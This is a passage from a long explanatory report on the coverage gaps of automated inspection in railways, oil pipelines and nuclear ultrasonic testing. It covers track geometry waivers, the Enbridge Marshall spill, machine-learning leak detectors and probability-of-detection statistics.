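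The 26% figure does show that most types of regulated defect lie outside the instrument's coverage, however often it is used. A geometry car that runs daily instead of monthly will find a widening gauge sooner, but it will be no more likely to find a crack that leaves the geometry unchanged. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reached a similar conclusion after an Amtrak train derailed at Joplin, Montana, in 2021. According to the senators' letter, it warned that automated inspections should not replace an inspector who physically examines the track.

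### Limits that rely on the same instrument

A railroad may keep inspecting once a week as long as its geometry cars find no more than 2.0 TGMS defects and 0.1 severe ones per 100 miles tested. A line with sound geometry but decaying ties and growing cracks in its joint bars would score close to zero and keep its waiver. The limits are a useful check on whether a railroad maintains its geometry, but they don't cover the other faults that will go unnoticed for longer with fewer visual inspections.

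Derailment reports provide a safeguard that does not depend on the instrument. Railroads must report derailments, so if faults outside the instrument's coverage become more dangerous, trains will eventually derail and the FRA will learn of it within a day. But derailments are too rare to reveal a moderate change quickly. Suppose that the waiver lines would normally have 20 track-caused derailments a year, and that fewer inspections raise the expected number to 25. Chance alone shifts such a count by four or five from one year to the next, so a single year's total could not show the increase, yet the FRA plans to consider further cuts after one year. Over the full five years, 125 derailments against an expected 100 would probably stand out, but the additional derailments would already have happened.

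The monthly reports provide a better check, because they must list the type and location of each defect found by people as well as by machines. A steady rise in decayed ties or broken joint bars would be an early warning. The FRA's inspectors can also examine the track themselves and compare their findings with the railroad's records. However, the waiver sets no limit on visually detected defects. If these defects doubled, the railroad would keep its weekly schedule unless the FRA intervened, whereas exceeding the geometry limits automatically restores the normal schedule. The FRA may also run its own geometry cars on waiver track. These would reveal a badly calibrated instrument, but they have the same gaps in coverage as the railroad's.

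The railroads argued that less frequent visual inspection is enough because the faults geometry cars miss are "slower growth in nature". This is probably true of rotting ties and poor drainage, but doubtful for rails and joint bars, which can crack slowly and then break suddenly. Even with twice-weekly inspections, the 22 hours between the fracture and the derailment at Adamuz would often fall between two inspections. Visual inspection is much better at catching the slow cracking than the sudden break.

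The size of the group over which a railroad calculates its rates also matters, and each railroad proposes its own groups. CSX put 40 subdivisions with 4,516 miles of track into one group, according to *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) by BMWED, the track workers' union. One full test of that group could find four severe defects without breaching the limit, even if all four were on the same subdivision, so a large group can hide a bad stretch of line. Union Pacific proposed ten groups totaling about 2,198 miles, BMWED reports, or an average of 220 miles each. In a group of that size, a single severe defect in one test gives a rate of 0.45, more than four times the limit, and the group may lose its waiver. But CSX has a strong reason to avoid a breach, because it would restore twice-weekly inspection on all 4,516 miles.

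### The first months of the waiver

BNSF and Union Pacific began using the waiver before CSX, which started on 1 July 2026. Union Pacific has published data from March onwards. BNSF's notice covered about 23,900 miles of track, far more than the other two combined.

*AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), by the union BMWED, counts about 3,573 defects found by people and 454 found by machines in the first month's reports from BNSF and Union Pacific, a ratio of almost eight to one. The railroads had long cited a ratio of two hundred to one in favour of the machines. The two ratios are compatible because BNSF's old figures covered only geometry defects, while the new ones cover every type. People also inspected the track at least four times as often as the required monthly machine run.

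Neither ratio is a detection rate. The union points out that inspectors found defects after the automated equipment had passed over the same territory, and concludes that the machines had not detected them. That is true, but it would not be surprising if most of these defects were decayed ties or loose joints. Geometry defects that a person found within a few days of a machine run would be more revealing. The FRA could count these using the dates, types and locations in the reports.

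The 3,573 defects nevertheless show how much still depends on inspectors. If inspectors visited half as often, they might still find all of these defects, but each would stay in the track longer. If inspections are evenly spaced and catch every defect, the average time to find a new one doubles from under two days to three and a half. If an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing a defect on each visit, the average rises from about five days to more than ten.

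The union also reports that BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested and Union Pacific more than 100, roughly 4–5% of the track in each case. Three of Union Pacific's routes exceeded the limit on severe defects, which could mean only one severe defect on each, given their size. Union Pacific reported three derailments on waiver track in just over a month. Without knowing their causes, nobody can say whether more inspections would have prevented them. According to the union, BNSF's first submission contained no derailment data. If so, it lacked the only required safety measure that doesn't depend on finding defects.

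Union Pacific's *What data shows about modern track inspections and rail safety*, however, states that the company still inspects more often than the waiver requires and that its inspection coverage grew from over 17,000 track miles in March to over 29,000 in June. If all of those miles were on the 2,198 miles in its notice, people inspected each mile about eight times in March and 13 times in June. The normal schedule is roughly nine times a month, so Union Pacific would have reduced its inspections only slightly in March and increased them by June. That may be good for safety, but it weakens the experiment. The FRA's letter states that a railroad that does not cut visual inspections cannot use its data to show that cutting them is safe.

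The same caution applies to Altoona, Pennsylvania, where Norfolk Southern trains derailed four times in 2026 on a line just west of the city. Two of the derailments, on 11 August and 23 October, happened after the waiver took effect there on 2 August. Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated inspection only as a supplement. If that is correct, reduced inspection cannot have caused either derailment.

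Some members of Congress want to end the experiment. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026), drafted in May, would require visual inspection twice a week on most main lines. It would also forbid any waiver whose alternative method "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions" in the federal rules. No single instrument could meet that standard, but monthly geometry measurement combined with weekly visual inspection arguably could, since together they cover all the defect types. The waiver rule might therefore achieve less than its supporters expect.

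### A defect that BNSF chose not to look for

A geometry car can detect only the faults its sensors can measure. A camera with a machine-learning model can in principle detect far more, including many faults on the unions' lists, but someone has to choose which defects to train the model on.

BNSF has such a system, called Track Health Optical Recognition, or THOR. It photographed 165,000 miles of track in 2025 and found 1,900 defects, according to Murphy (2026) of the University of Maryland's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism. At a conference in January 2026, BNSF's general director of rail, Matthew Keller, said that the company could "very easily" train the system to recognise load-bearing defects but was "intentionally not going down the path of trying to find" them. In these defects, a piece of metal gets jammed between the rail and the plate beneath it, so that the train's weight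 rests on one spot. Keller said that BNSF had thousands of them, and that it would have to slow trains to 25 mph for each one it found.

BNSF's spokeswoman replied that Keller had expressed personal views. She said THOR would need "significant further development" to detect these defects reliably, and that the company was concentrating on other defects it had found to be riskier. She and Keller agree that BNSF isn't currently training the model to find these defects, but they disagree about why.

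Keller also argued that BNSF had no data linking these defects to broken rails or derailments. But a company that does not systematically record a defect will have little data on what it leads to, so this lack of evidence is not very reassuring. According to the FRA's defect manual, these defects can cause a "complete and sudden" failure of the rail. BNSF may still be right that most of them are fairly harmless and that a 25 mph limit is excessive.

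Testing THOR only on the defects it was trained to find could produce an excellent detection rate, but the result would not count missed load-bearing defects. Human inspectors face the same incentive. In 2024 the FRA found that BNSF's inspectors often left load-bearing and other defects out of their reports, and it noted an apparent "reluctance" to report conditions that required a speed restriction. BNSF says it has since changed how it evaluates inspectors. Putting people back on the track would therefore not by itself ensure that these defects are reported.

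### Pattern recognition and the screws at Audenshaw

Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has replaced much of its routine foot inspection with a system called Plain Line Pattern Recognition. Cameras under a train film the track, software compares the images with how rails and fastenings should look, and staff review the possible faults it flags. Missing or displaced clips are typical finds. Network Rail introduced the system in the early 2010s, before the current generation of learned models. It covers plain line, meaning track without switches or crossings. Other instruments measure track geometry, in some cases from the same train.

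A freight train derailed at Audenshaw, near Manchester, on 6 September 2024 because of a fault that both kinds of inspection were poorly suited to find. Nine of its 24 loaded wagons came off the track as it crossed a bridge, and repairs closed the line for about eight weeks. On this bridge, screws held the rails' baseplates to timbers that ran lengthwise beneath the rails. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), Britain's official investigator, found that several screws had cracked from metal fatigue (*Derailment of a freight train at Audenshaw*, 2025). When they gave way, the rails spread apart and the wheels dropped between them.

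RAIB concluded that neither automated nor manual inspection could reliably detect this type of failure. Cameras and inspectors cannot see a fatigue crack in the buried part of a screw, and the head may look normal until the screw breaks. Sending more inspectors to do the same inspection would therefore probably not have solved the problem.

The accident also shows that track can pass a geometry test while the parts that hold it together are failing, contrary to the American railroads' claim that geometry reveals hidden faults. Network Rail regularly measured this track under load, and the results were within the permitted limits, so its standards required no further action. The screws that still held presumably kept the gauge acceptable until a train broke too many of them. One accident on an unusual form of track doesn't show how often geometry tests miss such faults.

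Screws had failed at the same places at least three times before, but the local team had neither recorded nor reported the failures, and Network Rail's own checks did not detect the omission for years. RAIB's calculations showed that fatigue would eventually break screws in this arrangement, and that heavier traffic since 2015 had shortened their life. With good records, an engineer could have predicted the danger without detecting any cracks, and replaced the screws on a schedule.

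### The video run before Hopetown Junction

Hopetown Junction in Darlington had not received the type of inspection that American unions consider overrated. On 31 January 2026, a chartered passenger train derailed there on a crossover between two tracks and ran back onto the rails. The crew did not realise anything had happened and continued to Shildon. RAIB's *Derailment at Hopetown Junction, Darlington, 31 January 2026* (2026) found that several sleepers were split and rotten, so the screws could not grip and the rails spread under the train.

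The last train to use the crossover had been a video inspection vehicle, on 14 January. Its footage showed that a joint which later broke was still intact, which helped investigators establish that the charter train had broken it. But the vehicle could not measure the gauge under load. RAIB does not mention any software that analysed the footage, so there is no reason to think a learned model or pattern recognition cleared the track. Network Rail's geometry trains did not cover the line.

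Inspectors checked the track every two weeks, most recently on the day before the derailment, and none of their last five reports recorded a problem at the site. A track engineer in the first week of the job there also inspected the crossover on 15 January to decide whether it was fit for a passenger train. The engineer noticed the poor sleepers but judged the fastenings tight. The battery in a measuring trolley had run out, so the team measured the gauge by hand. They found nothing that required action because the rails were close enough to their proper position without a train's weight on them.

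A geometry car would have had a good chance of finding this fault, because its weight would have pushed the loose rails apart. At Audenshaw, such measurements were available but gave no warning. The two accidents suggest that railways should choose inspection methods based on how the track is likely to fail. A lightly used crossover on old timber needs to be measured under load, even if people visit it every fortnight, and screws with a limited fatigue life need set replacement dates.

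Sensors beside the track have coverage gaps too. On 3 November 2025, a passenger train derailed after hitting a landslip near Shap, in Cumbria, and investigators have warned that slope monitors may miss sudden collapses. A monitor can detect the small movements of a slope that creeps for days before it gives way. But if heavy rain brings the ground down within minutes, there may be no earlier movement to detect, and a lower alarm threshold would not help.

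## Pipeline leaks and cracks explained away as harmless

When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010, alarms appeared within seconds, but the control room decided they were harmless. The pipeline's owner, Enbridge, learned of the rupture more than 17 hours later, when a gas utility worker phoned to report oil running into a creek. By then about 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) of crude oil had escaped. Enbridge had pumped 81% of it into the broken pipe while trying to restart the line, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil, and by mid-2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

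The leak-detection software used a physical model of the pipeline and an alarm threshold, not a learned model. People decided what the alarms meant.

### How the software looks for a leak

When a pipeline leaks, more oil goes in than comes out. The two amounts can also differ without a leak, because the quantity of oil inside the pipe changes with pressure and temperature. Enbridge's Material Balance System (MBS) therefore used a hydraulic model to calculate the expected flow in each section from live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density, then compared the result with the flow meter readings. If the difference exceeded the threshold, the system raised a 5-minute, 20-minute or 2-hour alarm. A shorter time indicated a larger leak.

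The model treated the pipe as full of liquid. If the pressure drops too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a void, which engineers call column separation. This is most common on high ground and also occurs when a line starts up or shuts down. Controllers normally fix it by pumping in oil until liquid fills the void. Until then, the software cannot predict the flow accurately and may raise an alarm even though nothing is leaking.

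But oil pouring out through a hole also leaves a void, and the software reports it the same way. A large rupture therefore produces the same sign that Enbridge's staff had learned to read as harmless.

### Seventeen hours of alarms

Enbridge controlled the Line 6B pipeline from Edmonton, Canada. The pipe burst at 5:58 pm, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms from the Marshall pump station appeared almost at once, and a 5-minute MBS alarm followed by 6:03. Two minutes later, the analyst who interpreted MBS alarms told the operator that column separation had caused it. The alarm soon cleared, as MBS alarms do when the oil stops moving. Two operators later told investigators that they had then stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall.

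Enbridge's written procedures listed signs of a possible leak and required an emergency call to field staff if three or more appeared. The sudden pressure drop, the automatic shutdown of the pump station and the MBS alarm made three, so following the procedures would have led to the right response.

The next shift's operator, who said nobody had mentioned the alarms, restarted the line at 4:04 am. The first MBS alarm came eight minutes later, and a second analyst also blamed column separation. A company rule required staff to shut the line down if they could not resolve column separation within ten minutes. The shift lead instead followed a draft procedure that allowed more time, and the pumps ran for about an hour. Oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons per hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. Another procedure required staff to treat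 any gap above 10% as a confirmed leak. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking."

When a supervisor joined the discussion, the analyst called the alarms false because the MBS was unreliable during column separation. The analyst was right about the software, but its unreliability didn't make the alarms false. There could still be a leak, and someone needed to check another way. The supervisor approved a second restart, which pumped oil into the broken pipe for another half hour.

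At 10:16 am, staff on the next shift asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager did not think it was necessary, partly because "we haven't had any phone calls", and agreed to a third restart. Residents had been calling the emergency services about a strong smell since the previous evening, but firefighters had looked for a gas leak and found none. The utility worker's call reached Enbridge at 11:17, before the third restart began, and staff started closing valves within minutes.

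Without the two restarts, roughly 160,000 gallons would have escaped, so even a correction just before 4 am could have prevented about four-fifths of the spill.

### How good was the harmless explanation?

The analysts had some reason to suspect column separation. In 2010 they received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per shift about MBS alarms across Enbridge's network, and one analyst estimated three in five were due to column separation. Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, said 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false.

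On this stretch of pipe, however, the explanation was weak. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, and staff had attributed only three MBS alarms on Line 6B to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. The operators could have checked both facts before accepting the analysts' view, but did not.

A rough calculation illustrates why the harmless explanation was reasonable at 6:05 pm but reckless by 5 am. The numbers are invented, except for the 60%, which comes from the analyst's estimate. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 MBS alarms comes from a rupture, and that the software indicates a void in every rupture and in 60% of the other cases. An indicated void then slightly raises the chance of a rupture, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 600. Now suppose that an hour of pumping fails to restore the pressure in 90% of ruptures but in only 1% of harmless cases. After the first restart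 failed to restore it, the chance of a rupture would have been about 1 in 8.

Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its control room attributed alarms to column separation and instrument error and kept pumping for more than an hour into a ruptured line at Grand Rapids, Minnesota. That spill released 1.7 million gallons and led to the ten-minute rule. One operator told the NTSB that by 2010 staff had become accustomed to exceeding the limit. Such a rule offers little protection against mistaken explanations if staff can suspend it whenever an explanation seems good to them.

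### The crack that Enbridge already knew about

Operators also look for damage before a pipe leaks. In an in-line inspection, a device travels through the pipe and records the condition of the wall. The contractor PII ran an ultrasonic crack-detection tool through Line 6B in 2005. The tool sent sound into the steel and measured the echoes, and could detect lengthwise cracks more than 30 mm long and 1 mm deep. Software and human analysts then sized and classified what it found.

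The inspection reported 7,257 features on the line, including six on the segment that later ruptured. One of the six was 51.6 inches (1.3 metres) long and lay exactly where the pipe would burst. The sensor detected the fault, but the classification and calculation that followed did not identify it as dangerous.

A junior analyst at PII labelled all six features "crack fields", meaning clusters of small cracks. During a final quality check, a supervisor changed the label to "crack-like", meaning a single crack. Enbridge dug up a crack field if its longest crack measured at least 2.5 inches. It dug up a crack-like feature only if the crack went more than 40% of the way through the wall or the pipe's calculated failure pressure was below the pressure used to test it. After the accident, PII concluded that the junior analyst had been right and that the longest crack in the cluster had measured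 3.5 inches, so Enbridge would probably have dug up the pipe if the supervisor had not changed the label.

The label "crack-like" meant that the decision to excavate depended on a calculation, and Enbridge's inputs made the pipe look stronger than it was. The company used a wall thickness of 0.285 inches, although the nominal thickness was 0.25, and ignored the tool's 0.02-inch margin of error. It also left out corrosion, even though the tool measured a crack's depth from the corroded surface, not the original one. The NTSB repeated the calculation and found that correcting any one of these three inputs would have put the crack on the list for excavation.

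Accounting for the corrosion alone could have greatly increased the estimated depth of the damage. PII's 2005 method put the crack's depth at 0.063 inches, or 22% of the assumed wall thickness. A corrosion inspection the year before had found up to 0.087 inches of metal missing at the same place. If the deepest points of the crack and the corrosion coincided, their combined depth was 0.150 inches, or 60% of the nominal wall thickness. Enbridge had both results but did not combine them.

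In 2007, another Enbridge pipeline ruptured at Glenavon, Saskatchewan, at a crack that a similar calculation had cleared. The company then began to allow for the tool's margin of error on that line, but it never redid the 2005 calculations for Line 6B. By July 2010, the crack at Marshall extended through 84% of the wall. A new crack-detection tool had entered the pipeline the day before the rupture but had not yet reached Marshall. Staff had closed valves at another pump station for the tool, which gave the control room another harmless explanation for the strange readings.

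### Learning "harmless" from old alarms

Automating the analyst's job would be a natural step. The American Petroleum Institute's guidance on leak detection, which the NTSB quotes, calls automatic evaluation of an alarm's cause "desirable". It also says that staff should evaluate every alarm individually and not readily assume a cause from past cases. A classifier trained on past alarms would provide the automatic evaluation but could easily violate the advice about past cases.

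Suppose an operator has 10,000 old alarms, each labelled with the cause an analyst recorded at the time. Ten are leaks, and none of those happened during a shutdown. A model trained on this log would probably learn that a void during a shutdown means column separation. It would then label the first alarm at Marshall as harmless column separation, as the analyst did, quite possibly with a very high confidence score.

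Testing the model on other alarms from the same log might not expose the problem. If an analyst once mistook a small leak for column separation and nobody ever found the oil, the log still lists that alarm as harmless, and a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

If the model also removes "harmless" alarms from the screen, fewer people can question them. At Enbridge, the terminal operator at the end of the line told colleagues that the line might be leaking. The operator on the third shift looked back through the data, noticed the large pressure drop during the shutdown, and told the shift lead, which led to the question about sending someone to look. Nobody acted on these doubts in time, but if the alarms had been hidden, nobody might have had doubts at all.

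Still, a model could do better than Enbridge's staff did by checking the terrain, alarm history and missing volume every time, without deferring to a confident colleague. It would probably be safest to use the model to generate an explanation, then test that explanation against the pipeline's behaviour. If the cause is column separation, for example, pumping should restore the pressure. If the pressure doesn't recover within ten minutes, operators should shut down the line and send someone to inspect it, regardless of the model's score. Enbridge already had a similar ten-minute rule on paper, so the hard part is preventing people or software from overriding it.

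Letting outsiders review the explanations later also helps. Enbridge's (2018) compliance report under a consent decree includes appendices on leak alarms and temporary suspensions of the MBS.

### Who finds pipeline leaks first

Members of the public often find a leak before the software does. Concawe, a research body of the European refining industry, has collected data on oil pipelines since 1971. Its latest survey, *Performance of European cross-country oil pipelines* (Cech, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026), covers data through 2024. Outsiders such as landowners and construction workers discovered 51% of the leaks from underground pipelines first, and automatic leak-detection systems discovered only 15% first. Over the last ten years, the systems' share was 24%. Its moving average rose towards 30% until 2016 and has since declined, which Cech and colleagues attribute to smaller leaks that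 are harder to detect.

These figures come from the industry itself and rest on few cases. Operators reported only nine spills in 2024, two of them caused by thieves. The figures are also not detection rates, because an excavator driver who hits a pipe knows about the leak before any software can. Such accidents and similar ones fell from 21 in 2005–2014 to five in 2015–2024, so the systems' share may have risen partly because fewer leaks had a witness. The survey also normally leaves out spills below one cubic metre, which are probably the hardest for the software to find, and it cannot include leaks that nobody has discovered.

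A leak found by an outsider may also have triggered the software's alarms. Marshall would count as a leak found by a third party in these statistics, although the MBS had raised alarms repeatedly. The statistics therefore combine leaks that the software missed with leaks that it reported and staff dismissed. Missed leaks call for better sensors or lower thresholds. But lower thresholds could lead staff to dismiss more real leaks, because more false alarms would make them more used to dismissing alarms.

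According to the Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's pipeline regulator, US rules now require an effective leak-detection system on all hazardous-liquid pipelines, and older lines had until October 2024 to comply. Line 6B already had a leak-detection system when it ruptured in 2010.

### A "100% accurate" detector on unfamiliar flows

Machine-learning leak detectors often achieve near-perfect scores in published tests. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined a model from their own research programme that had a reported accuracy of 100%.

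The data came from a six-metre laboratory pipe, about 5 cm wide, carrying a mixture of water and air. Two sensors recorded the pressure for 30 seconds each with no leak, with a 1.8 mm hole open, and with both that hole and a 3 mm hole open. The experimenters repeated this at 15 combinations of water and air speed, which gave 45 recordings per sensor, 30 of them with a leak. The model classified windows of these recordings up to five seconds long.

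In the original test, the model trained on the first part of each recording and was scored on the rest, so it had already seen every combination of speeds. Suleiman and colleagues instead withheld one combination at a time, trained the model on the other 14, and tested it on the withheld one. Accuracy fell to 59.1%, from the 93.3% they got with the original type of test. The model detected 89.8% of the windows with a leak but raised false alarms on 34.1% of those without one.

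The accuracy figure somewhat understates the detector's usefulness, because it counts confusing one hole with two as an error, and an operator mainly needs to know that there is a leak. The false alarms are the bigger problem. On a real pipeline, a detector with this rate would be in alarm about a third of the time when nothing was leaking. No control room could work like that, and its staff would soon look for ways to explain most alarms away as harmless.

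Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing a model. Suleiman and colleagues compared nine models, and the most accurate scored 61.6%, with 27.9% false alarms and 10.3% misses. A neural network scored 58.4% but made fewer of both errors that matter, with 16.4% false alarms and 8.0% misses.

At two of the higher-speed combinations, the main model scored exactly 33.3% in all ten runs, which is what it would score if it gave every window the same answer. Staff would quickly notice a model that always answered "leak", but one that always answered "no leak" would leave the pipeline without working leak detection at that flow, and nothing on the screen would show it.

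The leaks in this test were small and staged, and the flow was steady, with no start-ups or shutdowns. Every type of leak in the test also appeared in the training data. The pipe and holes were the same as in training, but the water and air moved at different speeds. This was a mild distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. At Marshall, a two-metre split opened during a shutdown, and valves upstream then closed for an inspection. The test does not show how a learned detector would handle that combination.

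## Machine learning in ultrasonic inspection of nuclear plants

The tool that measured the crack at Marshall used ultrasound, which inspectors also use to look for cracks in nuclear reactors. A machine learning model for this work has already passed an official test and gone into use as a screening system. On 3 June 2025, the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first to use machine learning to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. "Qualified" means that a separate body had tested the method and certified it for that job.

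### From echoes to miles of data

An ultrasonic probe sends short pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal. A crack reflects part of the sound, and the probe records the echo. The echo's delay shows how far away the reflector is, and its strength roughly indicates the reflector's size. Software places the echoes from successive probe positions side by side to form an image, in which a crack appears as a bright mark. Phased-array probes can send the beam in dozens of directions by firing their many small elements at slightly different moments.

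Welds in stainless steel have coarse grains that scatter and bend the sound, producing echoes even where there is no flaw. Welds between two different metals are even harder to inspect. A fixed limit on echo strength works poorly in this noise, so trained analysts judge the patterns by eye. Some cracks hardly appear in the recorded data, and a model that reads the data can't recover an echo that the probe never received. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined welds that a probe can only partly cover and found that shallow flaws, mostly less than 30% of the wall's depth, were the easiest to miss.

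Between 60 and 80 metal tubes pass through a reactor's lid, and inspectors scan the metal around each one. *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), an article in the Electric Power Research Institute's *EPRI Journal*, compares the data from one lid to a strip four miles long. Signs of a problem might take up a quarter of an inch, or about one part in a million. An analyst needs about 90 minutes per tube, or 90 to 120 hours per lid, and teams work around the clock because the reactor is shut down. Qualified inspectors are also becoming scarcer in the United States, according to *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, a technical report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

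A model could take over much of the work of reading ultrasonic data, but it needs examples of cracks to learn from. Real cracks are rare, and parts removed from a reactor may be radioactive. Engineers can grow cracks in test pieces called mock-ups, but these are expensive and often suit only one type of component. ASNT's *Machine Learning Is Here Now to Make the Inspector’s Life Easier* puts the number of examples needed at hundreds of thousands, about half of them with flaws.

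### What the analyst no longer sees

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) writes guidance for nuclear operators and the bodies that certify their inspections. Its *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) describes four ways to use a model. The model can check a person's finished analysis, mark suspicious areas while a person analyses everything, choose which areas a person analyses, or do the whole analysis alone. The first two uses are advisory, but in the third, ENIQ notes, the model takes over responsibility for every area it does not flag. ENIQ wants all four uses qualified, because even a second opinion can influence the analyst.

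In field trials, EPRI's model for reactor lids flagged about 3% of the data on average, although its developers had tuned it to favour detection. If the model flags every crack, cracks are about 33 times more common in the flagged data than in the full data. This should help an analyst who examines only the flagged data, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. But that analyst won't see any crack the model fails to flag, so the central question is how often the model misses cracks.

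### The probability-of-detection curve

Engineers answer that question with a test. They give the inspector, human or machine, a set of flaws of known size and record each as a hit or a miss. Inspectors usually find the large flaws and miss the tiny ones, with a mixture in between. An S-shaped curve through these results gives the probability of detection (POD) for each flaw size. A common choice is the logistic curve:

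POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − μ)/σ))

Here a is the size of the flaw, μ is the size that inspectors find half the time, and σ describes how gradually the curve rises. Software picks the values of μ and σ that make the recorded hits and misses most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and a very similar curve that uses the normal distribution.

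The flaw size with a 90% chance of detection is called a90. For the logistic curve it equals μ + σ ln 9, or roughly μ + 2.2σ. If μ is 2 mm and σ is 0.5 mm, a90 is about 3.1 mm.

That figure is an estimate from a limited number of flaws, so engineers also report a90/95, the upper 95% confidence bound on a90. If many teams repeated the study with fresh samples of flaws, about 95% would calculate a bound at or above the true a90. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 40 cracks in which a90/95 is about 27% larger than the estimated a90. With 160 cracks, the uncertainty would shrink by roughly half. A cautious operator compares a90/95, not a90, with the size of crack that could break the part before the next inspection.

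### Finding 29 flaws out of 29

Sometimes inspectors need to demonstrate the detection rate at only one flaw size. The usual test contains 29 flaws of that size, and the inspector has to find them all. If the true probability of detection were only 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. This is just below 5%, so a pass shows with 95% confidence that the probability is at least 90%. With 28 flaws, the chance would be 0.052, slightly above the 5% limit. A test that allows one miss needs 46 flaws, and a test for a 99% probability of detection needs 299 flaws with no misses.

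The test is hard to pass. An inspector who finds 95% of such flaws passes only 23% of the time, and one who finds 99% passes 75% of the time. A developer might therefore try again with a new version of its model, which makes an eventual pass weaker evidence. If ten versions each have a true detection rate of 90% and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. A pass is convincing only if the test flaws stay secret and the organisers count every attempt.

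The calculation also assumes that the 29 flaws are separate and representative of those in the plant. If a test contains 29 copies of one crack, a perfect score mainly shows that the model can find that crack. The test does not count false alarms, so a model that flags every inch of metal would pass.

### Why false-alarm rates must match

In the earlier example of a million images, the detector found 95% of the defects at one threshold and 80% at a stricter one, with a tenth as many false alarms. Xia and colleagues therefore state that engineers can compare the detection capability of two methods only at the same false-alarm probability. Otherwise, the method that appears better may simply have the lower threshold. The exception is when one method both finds more flaws and raises fewer false alarms. If a method is ahead on only one of these measures, engineers have to adjust the thresholds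 until the false-alarm rates match.

### Cracks that an average conceals

A 90% detection probability for cracks of a given size could mean that the inspector has a 90% chance of finding each one. It could also mean that the inspector almost always finds 90% of these cracks and almost never finds the other 10%. Both cases give the same curve, but the second is much more dangerous because inspecting again would not help find the missed cracks.

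An X-ray experiment with human inspectors came close to the second situation. Xia and colleagues simulated images of 105 weld cracks and had five inspectors examine each crack twice, about a week apart. They estimated that a crack had to be 33.4 microns deep, on average, for an inspector to just detect it. The standard deviation of this depth was 14.9 microns between cracks, 4.1 between inspectors, and 2.1 between one inspector's repeated attempts at the same crack. A crack's angle to the beam and the thickness of the weld around it therefore mattered much more than chance variation in an inspector's performance.

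These estimates imply an average a90 of about 53 microns. At that depth, inspectors would find most cracks nearly every time, but for the hardest 5% of crack-inspector pairings, the chance of detection would be below 1%. If repeat inspections were independent, an inspector who checked twice would miss 1% of cracks this deep both times, but the estimates imply nearly 9%. Having a different inspector do the second check would reduce this only to about 7%.

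Quantile POD addresses this problem by describing the hard cases. It gives the probability of detection that all but the hardest 5% of cases (or another chosen share) reach or exceed, rather than the average. In the X-ray experiment, a crack would have to be about 61 microns deep, rather than 53, for that probability to reach 90%. Xia and colleagues mention the argument that such a figure may be more appropriate where safety is at stake. Like the average, however, it covers only the kinds of crack included in the study.

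### Virtual flaws and the first comparisons with people

The shortage of cracks affects both training and testing. Engineers mainly try to get around it with virtual flaws. They scan a real crack in a mock-up, subtract the background and insert the crack's echo into scans of flawless metal. They can place the same echo in hundreds of spots, with different noise around each, and weaken it to imitate a smaller crack. The position matters because an analyst may easily see an echo where there is little noise but miss the same echo in a noisy weld.

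Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, used the technique to train a type of neural network designed for image recognition. They started with one stainless steel pipe weld and three cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep, and generated 20,000 training and validation images. They also copied parts of the scan showing undamaged metal from one place to another, so that the network could not succeed by recognising traces of the editing. The final test used 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks, which three experienced inspectors also examined.

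| | Reported detectable flaw size | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 3.0 mm | 36 |
| Inspector 2 | 2.7 mm | 917 |
| Inspector 3 | 5.6 mm | 2 |
| Model | 0.9 mm | 0 |

Detection figures mean little without false-call rates. Inspector 2 appears to find cracks half as deep as those Inspector 3 finds, but averaged more than four false calls per image. The model did better than all three inspectors on both measures, so its detection figure can be fairly compared with theirs.

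The 0.9 mm that Virkkunen and colleagues reported, however, is the size of the smallest crack the model found, not a true a90/95. Because the model found every crack, the data cannot show where its detection curve begins to fall, and the researchers added 30 imaginary misses at size zero to make the calculation work. They called the performance superhuman but acknowledged that three cracks cannot represent the variety of real ones. The 86 images with cracks contained versions of the same three cracks that the model had trained on, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would find a different crack.

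A harder test followed in 2021–2022, when researchers sent scans of a weld between different metals to inspectors around the world. *Virtual round robin 2* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and Siljama, 2023) reports that the files held 65 flaws, made from ten physical flaws and one simulated notch. The organisers chose mostly small, difficult flaws and used scans from many beam angles, as in a real inspection. People downloaded the files 23 times, but only five sets of results came back. Each set included between 16 and 52 of the flaws, with 3 to 18 false calls. A model that EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw had built for slightly different data found 64, with 23 false calls.

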